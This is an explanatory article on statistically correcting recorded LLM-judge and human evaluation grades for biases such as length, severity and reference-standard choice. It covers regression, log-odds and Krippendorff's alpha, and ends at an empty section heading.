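# Correcting recorded evaluation results for grader bias without re-running the evaluation

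## What recorded grades contain and what re-analysis can change

Developers and researchers test a language model by giving it questions or tasks and grading its output. The grader may be a person or a second language model, called an automatic grader, "autograder" or "LLM judge". Automatic graders now do much of this work. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says this is because human grading is expensive and slow. Both kinds of grader make systematic errors, such as marking everything harshly or rewarding length for its own sake. If the individual grades were recorded, an analyst can often re-analyse them to estimate what the results would have been without such an error, without producing new answers or re-running an automatic grader.

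HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has 5,000 scenarios and some 48,000 criteria for a good answer, and the model GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's decisions against those of doctors and found about as much agreement as doctors have with one another. Scores still tend to rise with length because a longer answer has more chances to meet some criterion that earns points, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some of the extra text may be useful to a patient and some may be padding, and the raw score does not separate them.

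OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every additional 500 characters, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate. GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2, the highest of the eight models in the card, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. That is 4.44 steps of 500 above 2,000, so the model loses 4.44 × 2.99 = 13.3 points and ends at 50.9, the lowest of the eight. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,764 characters and rises from 55.6 to 57.0. The adjustment requires no new answers or grading. OpenAI (2026) kept the same penalties in its later card for GPT-6 Astra.

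The reversal depends on the size of the penalty, which is 2.99 points per 500 characters. If it were below about 1.75 points, GPT-5.1 would still be ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Moving the 2,000-character mark to 3,000 would add 5.98 points to every model's score without changing the ranking.

### Three remedies and their prices

Re-analysis is an alternative to two more obvious remedies. An evaluator who distrusts the grades can generate new outputs, perhaps with an instruction to be brief, and grade those. The evaluator can also re-grade the stored outputs, using either the same grader with a better prompt or a different grader.

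Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many benchmarks. PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, is a convenient example because its generation and grading costs are separate.

| Remedy | What stays fixed | What is new | Cost for one agent on PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outputs | Questions | Outputs and grades | About $8,000, plus grading |
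| Re-grading | Questions and outputs | Grades | $1,320 with the model o3-mini as grader; about $16,600 with o1 |
| Re-analysis | Questions, outputs and grades | The calculation | No payment for model calls |

Each PaperBench attempt also occupies a graphics processor for 12 hours. Re-grading is not always cheap, because a strong grader can cost twice as much as the outputs it grades, as o1 does at $830 for each of 20 papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, and Hugging Face estimates that the same exercise with eight repeats would cost roughly $320,000. Re-analysis takes an analyst's time and a calculation on an ordinary computer.

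The meaning of a changed result also depends on what the remedy holds fixed. Re-running an evaluation produces new outputs, which differ from the old ones partly by chance. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when success requires consistency over eight runs. A shift of a few points after a re-run may therefore have nothing to do with the grader. Instructing the model to be brief also changes the behaviour being tested.

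Re-grading avoids both problems but introduces a new grader with its own biases. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, gives an idea of their size. The team scored OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench using Gemma-4-31B as the grader instead of GPT-4.1, and got a score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published. On the harder subset of questions, the score was 11.6 points higher. On a third version, HealthBench Consensus, it was 6.4 points lower, so Gemma can't be called the more lenient grader in general. The outputs also differed, because the team had to generate its own. The team still attributes the differences to the grader, because its run at low reasoning effort outscored OpenAI's run at high effort on the full test and the harder subset. That inference is fair, but it would have been unnecessary if the team had been able to re-grade OpenAI's stored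 outputs.

A re-analysis keeps the same outputs and grades, so any change in the results comes from the calculation, which anyone with the records can check. But the calculation can only adjust the recorded grades. If the grader overlooked a wrong dose and recorded a pass, adjusting for length or harshness will not reveal the mistake.

Re-analysis also needs the individual grades, with the grader, question, model and output behind each one. Many evaluators do not publish this data. Hugging Face complains that results usually appear as a single accuracy figure in a document or on a leaderboard, and it promotes Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation logs, as a remedy.

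### Formats of grade

Most recorded grades take one of three forms, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives sample prompts for each. A pass-or-fail grade answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. An ordered scale runs from worst to best, commonly 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A pairwise preference records which of two outputs the grader thought better, sometimes with a tie as a third option. Benchmarks may build one format out of another. A HealthBench score, for example, is a number out of 100 calculated from thousands of decisions about whether an answer met a criterion.

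The format of the recorded grades limits which biases can be detected. If a grader marks everything down by the same amount, the harshness shows clearly on a ten-point scale. In pass-or-fail grades it shows only for answers near the pass mark, because a very good answer passes anyway. In pairwise preferences it doesn't show at all, because both outputs are marked down equally and the better one still wins. The steps on an ordered scale may also be unequal. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skewed Score* that the move from 5 to 6 might cross some fundamental threshold while the move from 9 to 10 is a small refinement. Averaging such grades treats the two moves as equal.

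### Bias and noise

Here are invented grades from 1 to 10 for six answers. The expert's grades are the reference standard, meaning they count as correct.

| Answer | Length | Expert | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | Long | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | Short | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | Long | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Short | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Long | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
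| Average | | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Grader A has the simplest kind of bias, usually called severity. It scores every answer two points too low, so adding two points corrects it. Grader B is noisy. Its errors run in both directions and don't depend on answer length or anything else in the table, so no rule can correct its individual grades, although its average is right. Grader C's average is also right, but it is biased by length, giving long answers one point too many and short answers one point too few. Anyone who compared only the averages would accept grader C's scores, and would then favour whichever model wrote longer answers.

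More data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. Grader B's errors are typically about 1.4 points. If they are independent, the average of 100 grades will be off by around 0.14, and the average of 10,000 by around 0.014. Grader A's average will be two points too low however many answers it grades. Dubois and colleagues stress that ordinary measures of agreement between graders do not distinguish noise from bias. These measures show that graders disagree, but not whether the disagreement has a pattern that an analyst could remove.

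With only six answers, though, a noisy grader will often look biased by chance. Grader B shows no length effect because the invented errors cancel out exactly within the long answers and within the short ones. Real errors seldom cancel out exactly, so any estimate of bias includes some noise.

### Splitting a grade into contributions

The biases are easy to see in the table because every grader graded everything. In real records, the work is often divided unevenly. Suppose the expert and grader A split the answers of two models, X and Y, which deserve average grades of 7 and 6. Grader A, still two points harsh, happens to grade 80% of X's answers and 20% of Y's. X's average is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4 and Y's is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6, so the worse model gets the higher average.

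Most methods of re-analysis deal with this through regression, which treats every grade as a sum and estimates all the parts together:

grade = baseline + model + question + grader + (slope × length) + remainder

The model term is how far a model's answers are above or below the general level. The question term accounts for how easy or hard each question is, and the grader term is the grader's severity. The slope is the number of points each extra unit of length adds, and any other measurable feature of an output, such as its use of lists, can have a slope too. If a grader may favour a particular model, the sum needs another term for that pair. The remainder contains noise and the effects of anything left out of the sum.

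Fitting the regression means choosing the terms so that their sums come as close as possible to the recorded grades. In the example, the expert and grader A both put X one point above Y. The fit therefore gives a difference of one point between the models and two points between the graders, and the uneven division of work no longer distorts the comparison. This requires some overlap in which models the graders grade. If grader A had graded all of X's answers and the expert all of Y's, the averages would have been 5 for X and 6 for Y, and a harsh grader would have explained the gap exactly as well as a weak model.

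### Log-odds, and setting a term to zero

Adding up points works acceptably on a long scale but badly for pass-or-fail grades, because a model that passes 95% of the time cannot gain another ten percentage points. Statisticians therefore usually add the contributions on a different scale, the log-odds. An answer with an 80% chance of passing has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or four passes to every fail, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and smaller chances have negative log-odds. The scale has no floor or ceiling, so any sum of contributions converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

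The same approach works for the other formats. For pairwise preferences, the sum gives the log-odds that one output beats the other. For an ordered scale, the sum is a latent score, a continuous quantity assumed to underlie the grade. The fit also estimates the cutoffs on this score between adjacent grades, such as 5 and 6.

Setting a term to zero means fitting the regression with the term included, then recomputing the expected grades without it while keeping every other estimate unchanged. If a model wins 80% of its comparisons with a rival, its log-odds of winning are 1.39, and the fit might attribute 0.69 of that to its longer answers. Removing that part leaves 0.70, which is odds of about 2 to 1, or a win rate of 67%. Removing the same 0.69 would lower a win rate of 50% to 33%, but one of 98% only to 96%. Because the same bias in log-odds changes different win rates by different amounts,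 an analyst has to convert each prediction back to a win rate before averaging.

Leaving the length term out of the regression is a different operation, and the wrong one here, because the scores of models that write long answers would still include the credit for length.

The corrected result also depends on what zero means for the bias term. If the term is the difference in length between two outputs, zero means equal length. The meaning is less obvious for a grader term. In their basic model, Dubois and colleagues code it so that zero is the average of the graders, so if most of the graders are harsh, the "unbiased" result is harsh too. An analyst who wants the expert's standard has to code the term so that zero represents the expert.

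### Where the idea stands

Regression of this sort is an old method that has only recently been applied to automatic graders. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what an automatic grader would have preferred if both outputs had been equally long, using stored comparisons covering more than 120 models and 805 instructions. UK AISI's *Skewed Score* followed in 2025 with a general framework for many kinds of bias. (Its lead author, Magda Dubois, is not the Yann Dubois who led the 2024 paper.) The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and offers "counterfactual simulations without costly re-evaluation". The 2024 correction has stronger evidence behind it because it ran on a working leaderboard, where the adjusted ranking could be compared with one based on human votes.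 UK AISI's examples all use simulated grades, which are enough to demonstrate the calculation but provide little evidence of how well it works with real graders.

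## Stating the question and checking that the records can answer it

To calculate what the results would have been without the bias, an analyst must first specify what replaces it, such as equally severe graders, responses of equal length, or an expert's judgement. Each choice defines a different quantity and needs different records.

| Question | Quantity estimated | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| What would the scores and the agreement be if all graders were equally severe? | Expected grades, and the agreement between them, with every grader term set to the same value | The grader behind each grade; enough outputs with several graders to link all of them |
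| What would a model score if no grader favoured its own family? | The model's expected score with the extra credit for matching families set to zero | The family of each grader and each output; graders from at least two families, each grading outputs from both; ideally a grader with no tie to either |
| What would the win rate be if both answers were equally long? | The average predicted chance of winning with the length difference set to zero | The preference, the question, both models and both outputs, or at least their lengths |
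| What would the score be if experts had graded everything? | The share of outputs that experts would call correct, or the average grade they would give | Automatic grades for all outputs and expert grades for a sample of them |

Magda Dubois and colleagues and Yann Dubois and colleagues ask the first three questions between them. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ask the question about experts.

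The same records can give very different answers depending on what the correction adjusts for. Suppose a model writes long answers and every grader, human or automatic, gives long answers an extra point. Adjusting for grader severity changes nothing, because the graders are equally generous. Adjusting for answer length removes the extra point. Correcting scores to match the experts' grades keeps it, because the experts award it too. The designers of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, for example, at first didn't control for length because, according to Yann Dubois and colleagues, humans showed similar biases in the data. An evaluator who corrects scores to match human grades therefore can't claim that the scores are free of length bias.

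### Choosing the reference standard

Suppose two graders mark the same answers from models X and Y. Grader 1 gives an average of 6 and grader 2 an average of 8. Grader 1 may be harsh, grader 2 may be lenient, or each may be off by a point, and the grades would be identical in all three cases. The records show that the graders differ by 2 points but not who is wrong, so the analyst has to choose whose standard to use.

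| Reference standard | Adjustment | Model X | Model Y | Models that reach a pass mark of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | Subtract 2 from grader 2's grades | 6.5 | 5.5 | Neither |
| Grader 2 | Add 2 to grader 1's grades | 8.5 | 7.5 | Both |
| Their mean | Add 1 to grader 1's grades, subtract 1 from grader 2's | 7.5 | 6.5 | X only |

X stays a point ahead of Y throughout, so the choice doesn't affect their ranking, but it can affect whether each model reaches a pass mark.

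More grades from the same two graders would not settle the matter. The reason is visible in many-facet Rasch measurement, a standard statistical model of graders. In the form that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses, the log-odds of an output receiving one grade rather than the grade just below it are:

log-odds = quality of the output − severity of the grader − severity of the criterion − threshold between the two grades

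Adding 1 to every output's quality and every grader's severity leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Both sets of values fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to choose the zero point or take it from a convention.

Automatic graders can differ substantially in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 of them mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart. Measuring severity against the automatic graders' average instead of human scores moved the zero point but did not change the order of the graders or the 219-point spread. The choice of reference therefore doesn't affect whether one grader is 100 points harsher than another, but it can affect whether a grader is judged too harsh.

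Using the mean of the graders as the reference avoids having to decide who is right, but the mean depends on which graders are included. In the example, adding a third grader with an average of 4 would lower the mean from 7 to 6. The graders may also all be wrong in the same way. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that combining automatic graders is sound if they agree because they recognise quality, but makes the error worse if they agree because of a shared blind spot.

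"Human grades" is also too vague a standard to correct towards, because different groups of people can grade differently. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems that three experts and five crowdworkers had graded separately. The scores of one automatic grader, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated on average at 0.55 with the experts' grades and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed with one another, as each one's grades correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but their grades varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' grades but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. Correcting the automatic scores to the crowdworkers' standard would therefore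 have removed most of the differences between the systems.

Narayanan does not conclude that the experts are right. The experts also graded in two rounds and saw one another's first-round grades before the second, so the procedure may explain part of the contrast. The calculation is still worth repeating before adopting a reference standard. If model identity explains no more of the variation in the reference grades than chance would, those grades can't rank models, however consistent they are.

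### Five assumptions and how they fail

The records must contain the feature that causes the bias. If the outputs are on file, an analyst can still measure their length years later, but a grader's identity is usually lost for good if nobody stored it. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed a benchmark of code summaries in which three of nine annotators had graded each summary. The published data give three grades per summary but don't identify the annotators. The first column of grades therefore comes from more than one person, and nobody can tell from the data which of the nine was harsh.

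Features such as length must overlap across models, just as graders must. If all of X's answers exceed 3,000 characters and all of Y's are under 1,000, the records contain no comparison at equal length, and the "equal-length" win rate is an extrapolation. Yann Dubois and colleagues consider how a developer could exploit this by deliberately cutting off a model's answers wherever it performs badly. Shortness and poor quality would then coincide perfectly, so the regression could attribute the poor results to length, and the correction would raise the model's score. They put a mild penalty on the length term so that the fit attributes such failures to the model first.

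A third assumption is that the bias has the form the statistical model gives it. A severity term moves all of a grader's scores in one direction, but a grader might instead give good answers a point too many and weak answers a point too few. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, so the estimated severity is zero and the correction does nothing. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a similar pattern when they compared Gemma 3 and its successor Gemma 4 as graders of machine-learning research proposals. Which version was stricter depended on the proposal's quality. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine language models with human raters of hate speech. The models differed from the humans in severity, but also in how they used the rating scale and how they responded to the identity of the group under attack, and a single severity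 term per grader would miss those last two differences.

The grader must stay the same throughout the evaluation, but a log that names only one grader may contain scores from two versions of it. Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and had it score the same 300 proposals. Version 3.2 gave 93% of them a single score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. An analyst can correct the recorded scores if the new version shifts them all by the same amount. If it ranks the outputs differently, someone has to re-grade them. If it gives nearly all of them one score, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did, the scores contain too little information to correct.

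Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change in scoring policy by keeping the same model but telling it to reserve the top grade for flawless work and to choose the lower grade when in doubt. For re-analysis, a grader is therefore a model version together with its instructions and settings. When the log records a change in any of these, the analyst can treat the two periods as two graders, provided they overlap.

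Finally, the correction assumes that removing the bias would have left everything else unchanged. In SummEval, a more lenient expert might have led the others to give higher scores in the second round, and correcting that expert's scores for severity afterwards would not capture this effect. The problem is worse when grades decide what happens next. Suppose an automated research system revises only the proposals that score at least 7, and its grader is two points too harsh. Adding two points shows which proposals should have been revised, but their revised versions don't exist, so there are no grades to correct. For length, whether the assumption holds depends on whether the extra text made the answer better.

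### When the experts disagree

When experts disagree, the accuracy that a correction should recover depends on how their verdicts are combined. Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that human disagreement is either absent or resolved by a protocol set in advance. Suppose five experts mark 100 answers as pass or fail. They all pass 60 answers, all fail 20, and split three to two in favour of a pass on the other 20. The accuracy is 80% if the majority decides, 60% if a pass has to be unanimous, and 72% (60 + 20 × 0.6) if each answer counts for the share of experts who passed it. A correction that aims at one of these figures will look biased to a reader who expected another.

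Disputed outputs can make up a large part of a benchmark. He and colleagues re-analysed one in which six people graded 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, from 0 to 4 on how well each explained the reason for the change. All six gave the same grade to 21% of the messages, and their grades differed by at least two points on half. He and colleagues use the phrase "ground-truth illusion" for treating the median of such grades as the one correct answer.

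The median can also make an automatic grader look better than people, because the median of six grades varies less than one person's grade and is easier to agree with. Agreement is usually measured here with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative for anything worse. On the disputed half of the messages, GPT-4's agreement with the human median was 0.63, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

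Selecting disputed items also makes an automatic grader appear to outperform people, because people's agreement on those items is low by construction. To check this, He and colleagues put one of the human raters of the code summaries in the automatic grader's place and counted a summary as disputed when the other two disagreed. That human appeared to outperform the other two by more than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries. An analyst who uses a pooled human grade as the reference should therefore also report how well a human matches it when that human's own grade is left out of the pool.

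Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues go further and argue that many outputs have no single correct grade (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, 2025). Even one rater may find two grades defensible, for instance because the instructions don't define "toxic". If the form accepts only one answer, the rater picks one and the other is not recorded. Guerdan and colleagues prove, within their model of how raters choose, that single-answer records do not reveal which grades the raters found defensible unless the task's instructions settle such cases, for example by telling raters to choose "maybe" whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

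Forcing raters to choose one label hides how many would have accepted either. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 60 call a comment toxic and 40 call it harmless. Perhaps 60 thought only "toxic" was defensible and 40 thought only "harmless" was. Or perhaps 20 thought only "toxic" was defensible, while 80 accepted both labels and split evenly when they had to choose. A moderator who wants to remove whatever a reader could reasonably call toxic needs to know which is true, because 60% of raters would accept that label in the first case and 100% in the second.

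Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as graders on 11 tasks. The usual method, choosing the grader that agrees best with single-answer human grades, could select one that performed as much as 30% worse than the grader their own method selected. On toxicity, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last, although Mistral Small was the best of the eight when all defensible answers counted. Nobody had asked the human raters for every answer they found defensible, so the team simulated these under a range of assumptions, and the 30% figure depends on those assumptions. In the same simulations, a small amount of new human grading, about 100 outputs graded in both formats, was enough to estimate how raters reduce several defensible answers to one, and so to recover most of what the single-answer grades had lost.

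The argument is persuasive for toxicity or fluency, where the criterion leaves room for interpretation, but weaker for factual errors. An expert who passes a wrong dose has made a mistake, and a regression can estimate the severity of an expert who marks every answer a point below colleagues. Still, *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reasonably treats expert disagreement as part of what needs explaining and not only as dirty data. An analyst with the individual experts' grades can run the correction once for each expert's standard and once for the pooled grade. If model X beats model Y every time, the disagreement doesn't affect their ranking. If the winner changes, a single corrected score would hide the experts' disagreement about which model is better.

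### What to log

Few published datasets would allow this. Narayanan checked 13 that researchers use to validate automatic graders, and only SummEval supported an output-by-output comparison of two groups of human graders. Others had only one group, merged the grades or omitted the graders' identities. Evaluators can avoid these gaps by storing the following fields during grading.

| Field | Use in a later correction |
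|---|---|
| Separate identifiers for the question and the output | Matching different graders' grades of the same output. SummEval's identifier belongs to the news article, so matching on it alone collapses 1,600 summaries into 100 |
| Model and version that wrote the output, with its prompt and settings | Comparing models and detecting self-preference |
| Full text of the output | Measuring length, or any feature that nobody thought of at the time |
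| A stable code for each human grader, and the group the person belongs to | Estimating severity and choosing a reference standard |
| Exact version of each automatic grader, with its instructions and settings | Estimating severity and self-preference, and noticing a change of grader |
| Every grade as given, including repeats, ties and invalid values, before any rounding or averaging | Separating bias from noise |
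| The automatic grader's full reply | Checking that the software read the grade correctly |
| For pairwise preferences, both outputs and the order in which the grader saw them | Correcting for length, or for a liking for whichever answer comes first |
| Date and round of grading, and whether the grader could see other people's grades | Finding changes over time and grades that influenced one another |
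| The rule for choosing which outputs humans graded | Judging whether the labelled sample represents the rest |
| All the grades that a grader found defensible, where the instructions leave room | Applying a different rule to disputed outputs |

Even an exact version name may not identify a grader. Sunkavalli points out that some suppliers' model names are aliases, which the supplier can redirect to a different model. The study therefore had every automatic grader mark the same 12 essays at three points during data collection. One supplier withdrew its model partway through, which made further grading with that model impossible. Severity shifted in all five of the study's comparisons between an older and a newer model, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of these shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100. The grades for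 such a set also belong in the log, because its essays may be the only ones marked both before and after a grader changes.

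## Removing differences in severity and recomputing agreement

Graders can seem to disagree about which answers are good when they differ only in how severely they grade. To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Dubois and colleagues estimate each grader's severity, subtract it, simulate the grades that would have resulted, and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha.

### How a severity gap lowers alpha

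Suppose two graders mark the same five answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Grader 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

They agree on the order of the answers and on the distances between them, but grader 2 always gives three points less. Alpha compares how far apart the grades of one answer are with how far apart grades are in general. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, a guide to software for calculating alpha, gives a formula for grades with equal steps ("interval" alpha) that amounts to:

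alpha = 1 − (average squared difference between two grades of the same answer) / (average squared difference between any two grades)

The two grades of each answer differ by 3, so the first average is 3² = 9. The ten grades form 45 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 425, so the second average is 425 / 45 = 9.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 9 / 9.44 = 0.05, barely above chance. If the analyst adds 3 to each of grader 2's grades, the two rows become identical, the first average falls to 0 and alpha rises to 1.

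The same calculation for other gaps between the two graders gives:

| Severity gap in points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

At a gap of four points, alpha is negative even though the graders rank the answers identically. Correlation, by contrast, is 1 in every column, so it does not reflect the gap at all. In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, the automatic graders' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, despite the 219-point spread in severity.

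*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2021) shows that alpha also works with more than two graders, unordered labels and missing grades. The versions of alpha for different types of labels differ in how they measure the distance between two grades. For unordered labels, every mismatch counts as 1. Answers with only one grade are left out of the calculation.

A small rise in alpha after the subtraction is not evidence of a severity gap, because the analyst estimates the gap from the same grades, and two graders' averages will differ somewhat by chance. If two graders mark at random, alpha is 0 on average. Subtracting each grader's own average raises it to 1 / (2 × the number of answers), which is 0.10 for five answers and 0.005 for 100.

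### The ordered logistic model

Adding three points worked in the example because grader 2 never gave more than 7. An 8 would have become an 11, which is off the scale. Dubois and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the latent score instead of the grade. In their ordered logistic model, cutpoints divide the latent scale into grades, and each cutpoint gives the chance of a grade at or below a certain level:

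log-odds of grade j or lower = cutpoint above grade j − latent score

In one of their fits, the cutpoint between grades 5 and 6 is 1.29 and the cutpoint between 6 and 7 is 3.11. For an answer with a latent score of 2, the log-odds of a 5 or lower are 1.29 − 2 = −0.71, which is a chance of 33%. The log-odds of a 6 or lower are 3.11 − 2 = 1.11, which is a chance of 75%. The chance of exactly 6 is 75% − 33% = 42%.

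Now suppose a harsh grader, whose severity lowers the latent score by 2, marks the same answer. The latent score falls to 0, and removing the severity term restores it to 2.

| | 4 or lower | 5 | 6 | 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the harsh grader's term | 45% | 33% | 17% | 4% |
| With the term removed | 10% | 23% | 42% | 25% |

The adjustment changes the probability of each grade but cannot produce a grade off the scale. The fit estimates the cutpoints from the grades, so the adjustment doesn't assume that all grades are equally wide. In this fit, grade 6 covers 1.82 units of the latent scale and grade 9 covers only 0.62.

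The latent score is itself a sum:

latent score = baseline + grader + model + question + grader-by-question

The grader-by-question term allows a grader to be unusually harsh or lenient on particular questions. A grader-by-model term would allow a grader to favour particular models, but this version leaves it out. In the simulated dataset, two models each answer four questions 25 times, and every grader marks all 200 answers.

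Dubois and colleagues fit the model with Bayesian methods, which produce many sets of plausible values for the terms, called draws, instead of a single best estimate. These methods require the analyst to state which values are plausible before seeing any grades. Dubois and colleagues give each term a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which makes values beyond 2 in either direction unlikely. This choice has little effect when there are plenty of grades, but when there are few, it pulls the estimated severity towards 0, so the subtraction removes too little.

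When there are only two graders, Dubois and colleagues code one as +1 and the other as −1, so the gap between them is twice the estimated coefficient. Reporting the coefficient as the gap would understate it by half.

Before subtracting anything, the analyst should check that the grader term belongs in the model. Dubois and colleagues fit versions with and without the term and compare how well each predicts grades left out of the fit, using leave-one-out cross-validation and a related measure, the Widely Applicable Information Criterion. Better prediction justifies keeping the term but does not establish that any particular grader is harsh. To assess that, they check whether the term's 95% credible interval, the range that contains it with 95% probability, excludes 0.

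A gap can also be real but too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a range of negligible values in advance, and mention −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale as a common choice. If the whole credible interval is inside that range, the analyst can treat the graders as equally severe and leave the grades unchanged.

In the simulated data, the human grades were clearly higher than the automatic ones. The grader-by-question terms were small and their intervals included 0, so the disagreement looked like a general difference in severity rather than an effect of particular questions.

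### Subtracting severity and simulating the grades

The rest of the procedure turns the fitted model into a new value of alpha.

1. Take one draw, meaning one plausible set of values for all the terms and cutpoints.
2. For every recorded grade, add up the latent score without the grader term.
3. Use the cutpoints to convert the latent score into a probability for each grade, and pick a grade at random with those probabilities.
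4. Calculate alpha from the complete set of simulated grades.
5. Repeat with other draws. The middle 95% of the resulting alphas is the uncertainty interval.

HiBayES, UK AISI's open-source package for the method, uses up to 1,000 draws in the example code of its *Skewed Score Analysis*. Because simulated grades contain fresh random noise, the analyst should also run the same steps with the grader term left in, then compare the simulated alphas with and without severity.

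Dubois and colleagues found that alpha was below zero in the original grades and in the simulation that kept the grader term. Alpha was substantially higher after the subtraction, so they conclude that most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity. That conclusion applies only to these grades, which were all simulated.

The adjusted alphas were also more spread out. Dubois and colleagues think this is most likely because the grader term had accounted for individual differences in scoring, and removing it left those differences unexplained, which added uncertainty.

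That explanation is doubtful because the subtraction adds no randomness to step 3. The model assumes the same amount of noise around the latent score before and after the subtraction. Two other features of the calculation could widen the spread. One is the formula for alpha. When the severity gap is large, it dominates both averages in the formula, so random differences between grades hardly affect the ratio of those averages. With two graders and many answers, alpha approaches −1 as the gap grows, regardless of any other differences between the grades. Once the gap is removed, alpha depends entirely on the remaining differences, so it varies more from one simulation to the next.

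The other possible cause is that the fit can't fully separate the grader term from the grader-by-question terms. If a grader is harsh on all four questions, the model can put this in the general grader term or in the four question terms. The predicted grades are the same either way because they depend only on the total. One draw may put nearly all the harshness in the general term and another only two-thirds of it, so subtracting the general term leaves a different gap each time. An analyst can prevent this by averaging each grader's question terms within every draw and removing the differences between those averages too.

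### What the adjusted alpha can miss

A higher alpha after the subtraction is evidence that the graders rank the answers similarly, but their ranking may still be wrong. If an expert would have given the five answers in the first example 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, both graders have the order exactly backwards, and their adjusted alpha is still 1. A bias that all the graders share, such as a liking for long answers, can raise alpha because it shifts their scores for the same answers in the same direction.

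The adjusted alpha can also be too low. The latent score in the published model depends on the grader, the evaluated model and the question, but not on the individual response, so all 25 answers that one model gave to one question have the same latent score for a given grader. The simulation then draws the human's and the automatic grader's grades for each answer independently. If the real graders agreed on which of the 25 answers were good, the simulated grades lose that agreement.

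How much this matters depends on where the variation in the grades comes from. Hughes shows that, in the simplest case, alpha equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between the answers. Suppose that, after severity is removed, questions and models account for 1 unit of variance, the quality of individual responses for 2 units, and noise for 1. The true alpha is (1 + 2) / 4 = 0.75, but the simulation treats the 2 units as noise and gives 1 / 4 = 0.25.

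The first example is the extreme case. If all five answers came from one model answering one question, the fit would include a severity gap between the graders but no term to distinguish the answers. With that gap subtracted, both graders' simulated grades would be random draws from the same distribution, and alpha would average 0. Shifting the recorded grades by three points instead gives an alpha of 1.

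HiBayES's code passes only the grader, the question and the simulated grade to the alpha calculation, so its alpha measures how much graders agree about which questions the models answer well. The method is adequate for this because the question terms preserve that kind of agreement. It can't show whether graders agree about which of two responses to the same question is better, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know about a grader.

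One remedy is to add a term for each response to the model, which the fit can estimate because every response has several grades. If all the graders marked the same responses, the analyst can also run a simpler check without a model, by subtracting each grader's average from that grader's recorded grades and calculating alpha directly. This assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, but it keeps the grades of each response together. If the result is much higher than the simulated alpha, the model probably leaves out agreement about individual responses.

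An analyst can also compute an uncertainty interval for the direct calculation. Hughes draws answers at random with replacement, keeping all the grades of an answer together, and recalculates alpha for each new sample. For an adjusted alpha, the analyst should also recalculate the graders' averages for each sample. Hughes found in simulations that a different resampling method, which two other software packages use, gave intervals that were far too narrow. That method's 95% intervals could contain the true value as little as 74% of the time.

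### Many-facet Rasch measurement

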